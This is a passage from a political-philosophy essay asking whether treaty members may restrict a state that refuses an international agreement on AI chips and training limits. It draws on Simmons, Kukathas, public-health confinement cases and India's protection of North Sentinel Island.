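Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates whether a state is a good thing to have from whether it has a right to rule a particular person, two questions that political philosophers often run together. An insurance company may be efficient, honest and generous, but those virtues don't entitle it to make anyone a customer. Similarly, Simmons thinks a state's merits may give people a reason to support it, but it gains the right to command someone only through its actual dealings with that person, and he thinks this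 requires consent. On his view, no existing state has this right over most of its subjects.

If he is right, a treaty could be wise and fair and still have no authority over a government that never signed it. Immanuel Kant took the opposite view, which is close to Varden's reply to Nozick. As Simmons summarises him, Kant thought that a neighbour who stays outside any common legal order injures other people just by living near them, because they have no security against him. Kant concluded that everyone has a duty to enter such an order.

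Simmons argues that people who already live in a secure society lose very little when a neighbour stays out, provided he refuses openly and respects their rights. Any threat he poses is small and easy to counter, and surely smaller than the threat from wicked fellow members or other states. This is convincing for a hermit, but a government with an enrichment plant may pose a threat that is neither small nor easy to counter. The argument therefore supports respecting its refusal to join, but not its refusal to limit the plant.

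Simmons also explains how members could act without authority over the holdout. He says that anyone may restrain a would-be rapist, and that even the Nazi government, which had no right to rule, was justified in punishing rape. People in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a swimmer who would sink it. Members who restrict a dangerous laboratory could likewise claim that anyone would be entitled to do the same.

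This justification allows members to stop the danger, but not to make the holdout pay dues, obey majority votes or file reports on harmless industries. It is also available to everybody, so a holdout could use it against a member that broke the limits. That makes it awkward for members to rely on if they exempt themselves from their own rules.

The hardest case for Simmons is an agreement that fails unless everyone joins. He says that if an institution cannot survive without unwilling people, that only shows it has no right to force them. Yet he also says that a person may stay out of an arrangement essential to other people's well-being only if it can succeed without that person. The two claims are compatible if someone can have a duty to join that nobody may enforce. Finke describes an agreement that one capable outsider could bring down. On that reading, the outsider might be wrong to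 refuse, but the members would still have no right to make it sign. They could restrict what it builds because of the danger, whether or not it had a duty to join.

### Kukathas on leaving dissenters alone

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than most in defending people who want to live apart. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) treats freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) explains that the title compares society to a sea and associations to islands that set their own rules and that people may leave. In *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, Kukathas (2018) concludes that a free society should tolerate even groups that care nothing for liberty and threaten to undermine it.

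*Two Constructions of Libertarianism* describes two imaginary societies that both forbid aggression, defined as being the first to use or threaten physical violence. In the Federation of Liberty, people leave every community alone as long as it doesn't attack outsiders, however badly it treats those inside. In the Union of Liberty, everyone must respect liberty within their own community too, except where people have agreed to give some of it up.

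Under the Federation's rules, treaty members could withhold their goods, because refusing to sell is not violence. They could not obstruct peaceful trade between others, and they could disable a facility only in self-defence. They also could not force an inspection. Kukathas says an outsider who suspects abuse inside a community may not demand to see its premises or records. The members could still refuse to sell chips until the holdout let inspectors in. This is a reasonable compromise, because the holdout can decide whether the chips are worth an inspection.

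The Federation has no obvious rule for accidents, though. A careless laboratory neither uses nor threatens violence, so its neighbours would have to wait for a leak before acting. To act sooner, they would also need something like Nozick's account of risk. Kukathas warns that the Federation might contain very little liberty, since some of its communities could keep slaves.

A government can refuse terms that some of the people it governs would accept. A doctor in a holdout state, for example, may be quite willing to admit inspectors in exchange for a scanner. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Response to Kukathas and Jennings* (2016), Kukathas says one strand of liberalism held that people unwilling to agree should be "left in peace or permitted to depart". He adds that any group that breaks away will have its own dissenters, some of whom will prefer the outside power to their own.

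Members can respect both the doctor and the government up to a point. In the Federation, outsiders may broadcast to people in a closed community but may not insist that its leaders let the signal through. Members could similarly announce that any hospital may buy equipment if it accepts inspection. If the government forbids the hospital to accept, members should leave the offer open, but they have no right to send troops to deliver the equipment.

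### Health, dependence and the definition of danger

The holdout has three good replies to the claim that limited isolation respects its choice. It can say that a general-purpose technology is too useful to do without, that its dependence on members will eventually force it to join, and that the members have defined the danger to suit themselves.

A government can refuse a seat on a treaty body without refusing better cancer treatment or a growing economy. The members can offer to supply it with medicines or rent it computing power. These substitutes may be adequate for health and much of the economy, but they are of little use for defence, because no government would sensibly run its air defences on computers that a rival could switch off.

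A better answer is that the members accept the same limits. If nobody may train an AI system above a certain size, the holdout does not fall behind because it cannot train one. This answer could justify the training limits in the draft AI agreement, but not the rule that only members may own large groups of chips. The answer is weak when it comes from the five recognised nuclear powers, which have kept their weapons, or from the United States, which denies China chips that American companies use freely.

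The objection about dependence is harder to answer. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, want to protect freedom of conscience, as Kukathas does, but they argue that the freedom to leave a community is not enough for people who lack the means to use it. Similarly, a state whose hospitals and power stations all run on members' technology may be free to stay outside a treaty but lack the means to do so, like a worker with no savings who is free to resign.

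Members may reply that an offer isn't coercion just because somebody badly needs it. That is often true, but it depends on whether the members created the need. One test is to compare the holdout's position with how it would have fared without the treaty. If members invent a medicine together and share it only among themselves, the holdout is no worse off. Simmons would accept this, since he thinks a state may give fewer benefits to people who decline its duties. If members cut off spare parts that the holdout's power station has bought for twenty years, they have made the holdout worse off, and only a danger could justify that.

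Simmons also complains that many philosophers praise voluntary membership without trying to make it more voluntary. He suggests that states could offer different classes of citizenship, a status for residents who don't want to be citizens, and help for people who wish to emigrate. A treaty could similarly create a status for states that keep its limits without joining, and provide help finding other suppliers for ordinary goods. Members would lose some influence, which is probably why few treaties offer such terms.

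The complaint about who defines the danger resembles Kukathas's worry about the Union of Liberty. The Union needs a single authoritative view of what liberty requires, and no community may follow a different one. A treaty that sets one worldwide standard for which computers are too dangerous to own similarly binds states that disagree with it.

The members can fairly reply that the limits would mean nothing if each state judged its own laboratories. People who would die in a laboratory accident have as good a claim to judge the risk as the laboratory's owners. But neither side is impartial, so the members would do better to publish the criteria in advance, apply them to themselves too, and let scientists from a neutral country examine disputed cases. The complaint is also weaker when the evidence is good. Chemists in any country can check whether CFCs destroy ozone, but whether a training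 run could lead to superintelligence is still a forecast.

Together, these replies imply that limited isolation can respect a refusal to join the treaty if the holdout has a workable way to stay outside it while observing its limits. It does not respect a refusal to limit the danger itself, but it doesn't have to, because nobody has a right to impose that danger on others.

### Would the restriction end with the danger?

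Members often have several aims, and some will be tempted to describe pressure to join as protection. One question can help to tell the two apart:

*If the danger ended but the holdout still refused to join, would the restriction end?*

If it would not, the members are either punishing the refusal or trying to reverse it. They may have reasons for this, but they can no longer say they are only protecting themselves.

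The restrictions on Hickox do well by this standard because they had no purpose after the incubation period, regardless of her opinion of the governor. Mallon's case is less clear, since the danger never ended. If somebody had found a cure in 1920, the health department would have had no reason to hold her, even if she still insisted that she had never infected anyone. Enhorn's confinement does worse, because the Swedish court extended it in 1999 partly for his refusal to accept help from the hospital's staff, which was not itself a danger.

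Among the treaties, the Montreal Protocol comes closest to clearly respecting a refusal, because it exempts countries that comply without joining. The revised American shrimp rules respect a refusal too, but the first version did not, because it also shut out turtle-safe catches from uncertified countries.

For India, the answer depends on which danger suppliers feared. If they feared that their own uranium would end up in a bomb, inspecting that uranium would have removed the danger, but after 1992 they would still have denied India the uranium. If they feared India's arsenal as a whole, the danger never ended. The 2008 exemption lifted the restriction while the arsenal and the refusal both remained, so the suppliers had evidently changed their minds about something else.

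The sanctions on North Korea might not end if it disarmed, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto their removal. China has not refused an agreement on AI chips, so the test for the chip controls has to be whether they would end if the danger ended but China remained a rival. To the extent that the controls protect an American lead, they would stay in place.

The draft AI agreement oddly sets a clearer end point for air strikes than for a trade restriction. An attack on a data centre must stop once the target has verifiably given up the dangerous work, but a peaceful non-party that kept to every limit would still have no general right to buy AI chips.

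The question does not measure how many people a restriction burdens or how heavily. Even if San Francisco's health board had reopened Chinatown as soon as the plague was over, that would not have excused confining 10,000 people because of nine deaths. The question also relies on what the members say they would do, and they can easily say yes. Their answer is more credible if they have written the end condition into the rules and someone else decides when the holdout has met it.

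Isolation limited to dangerous technologies is harder to apply when the holdout refuses inspection, since nobody can then show that the danger has ended. Members should still distinguish refusing inspection from refusing to join. If the holdout rejects every way of checking, even by neutral inspectors, the restriction may continue because the evidence is missing, and members should give that as the reason.

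The question fails most seriously when the danger is something the holdout could build later. A country that has closed its only large data centre still has engineers who know how to build another, just as India still had scientists who knew how to make a bomb between its nuclear tests. If that knowledge counts as the danger, members can promise to lift the restriction when the danger ends and never have to do so.

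Members can make the question useful again by comparing the time a holdout needs to rebuild with the time they need to notice and respond:

*Time to spare = time to rebuild − time to discover − time to respond*

Suppose a holdout would need 12 months to rebuild its data centre without imported chips. Inspectors visit every three months, and the members need another four to respond. Even if the holdout started the day after a visit, the members would have five months to spare, so they have little reason to restrict anything but the chips. If imported chips let the holdout rebuild in four months, the record speed on which Finke based his notice period, the members would be three months too late. That would justify continuing to deny the chips, or at least monitoring much more closely any they sold, but it would not justify banning textiles.

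These figures would be uncertain, and a holdout might hide its preparations. The method also works badly for research, because a new training technique could spread around the world in a day. Still, under this method the holdout could earn relief by accepting more frequent visits, even though it can't erase what its engineers know.

### North Sentinel Island

Some people do want isolation. The Indian government estimates that about 50 people live on North Sentinel, an Indian island in the Bay of Bengal. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026) reports that India bars outsiders from the island and from the sea within five kilometres of it. In 2018 the islanders shot dead John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. According to NDTV, an Indian minister later told parliament that the government respects the islanders' way of life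 and has therefore adopted an "eyes-on and hands-off" practice.

The exclusion zone restricts outsiders, who are also the source of the danger. Mongabay-India (2018) quotes a scientist who warned that exposure to a new environment could cause the islanders severe health problems. Arab News cites the campaign group Survival International as saying that outside diseases reduced the Great Andamanese peoples on nearby islands by as much as 99%. In 2025 police arrested an American who had spent five minutes on the island with a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, hoping to become a YouTube star. He spent 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161, which seems a light penalty for risking other people's lives.

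India's policy on North Sentinel carries out what appears to be the islanders' own wish, whereas technology denial deprives a state of chips it wants because it rejects the treaty. Members therefore can't defend denial by pointing to North Sentinel, even if both policies leave people alone in some sense. A better comparison would be a holdout that asked its neighbours to keep their chips out, and helping it do so would hardly be a restriction.

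If the islanders began to welcome visitors, the risk of disease would remain. India could then admit a few healthy people after quarantine, which would be less restrictive than keeping everyone away. If it continued to bar all visitors, it would be protecting the islanders against their own choice and could no longer claim to be respecting their refusal.

Nobody can be sure how much the islanders have refused, either. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in official visits between 1986 and 2004, told the news agency AFP that he saw no sign of hostility. He favours closely regulated meetings, partly to warn the islanders that other people are trying to reach them. Survival International believes the islanders have made their wishes clear. Chau's death is good evidence that they do not want uninvited strangers, but weaker evidence that they would turn down a warning or a medicine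 if they understood it. However, a visit to find out might bring the disease.

Watching from a distance avoids that risk. The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025) reports that officials have considered using thermal imaging to count the islanders in India's 2027 census. The islanders have not agreed to this, and a count would do them little good unless officials also used it to detect an epidemic. Treaty members who photograph a holdout's data centres from space also lack permission, but they have a stronger reason to watch, because they too could be harmed if something went wrong inside.
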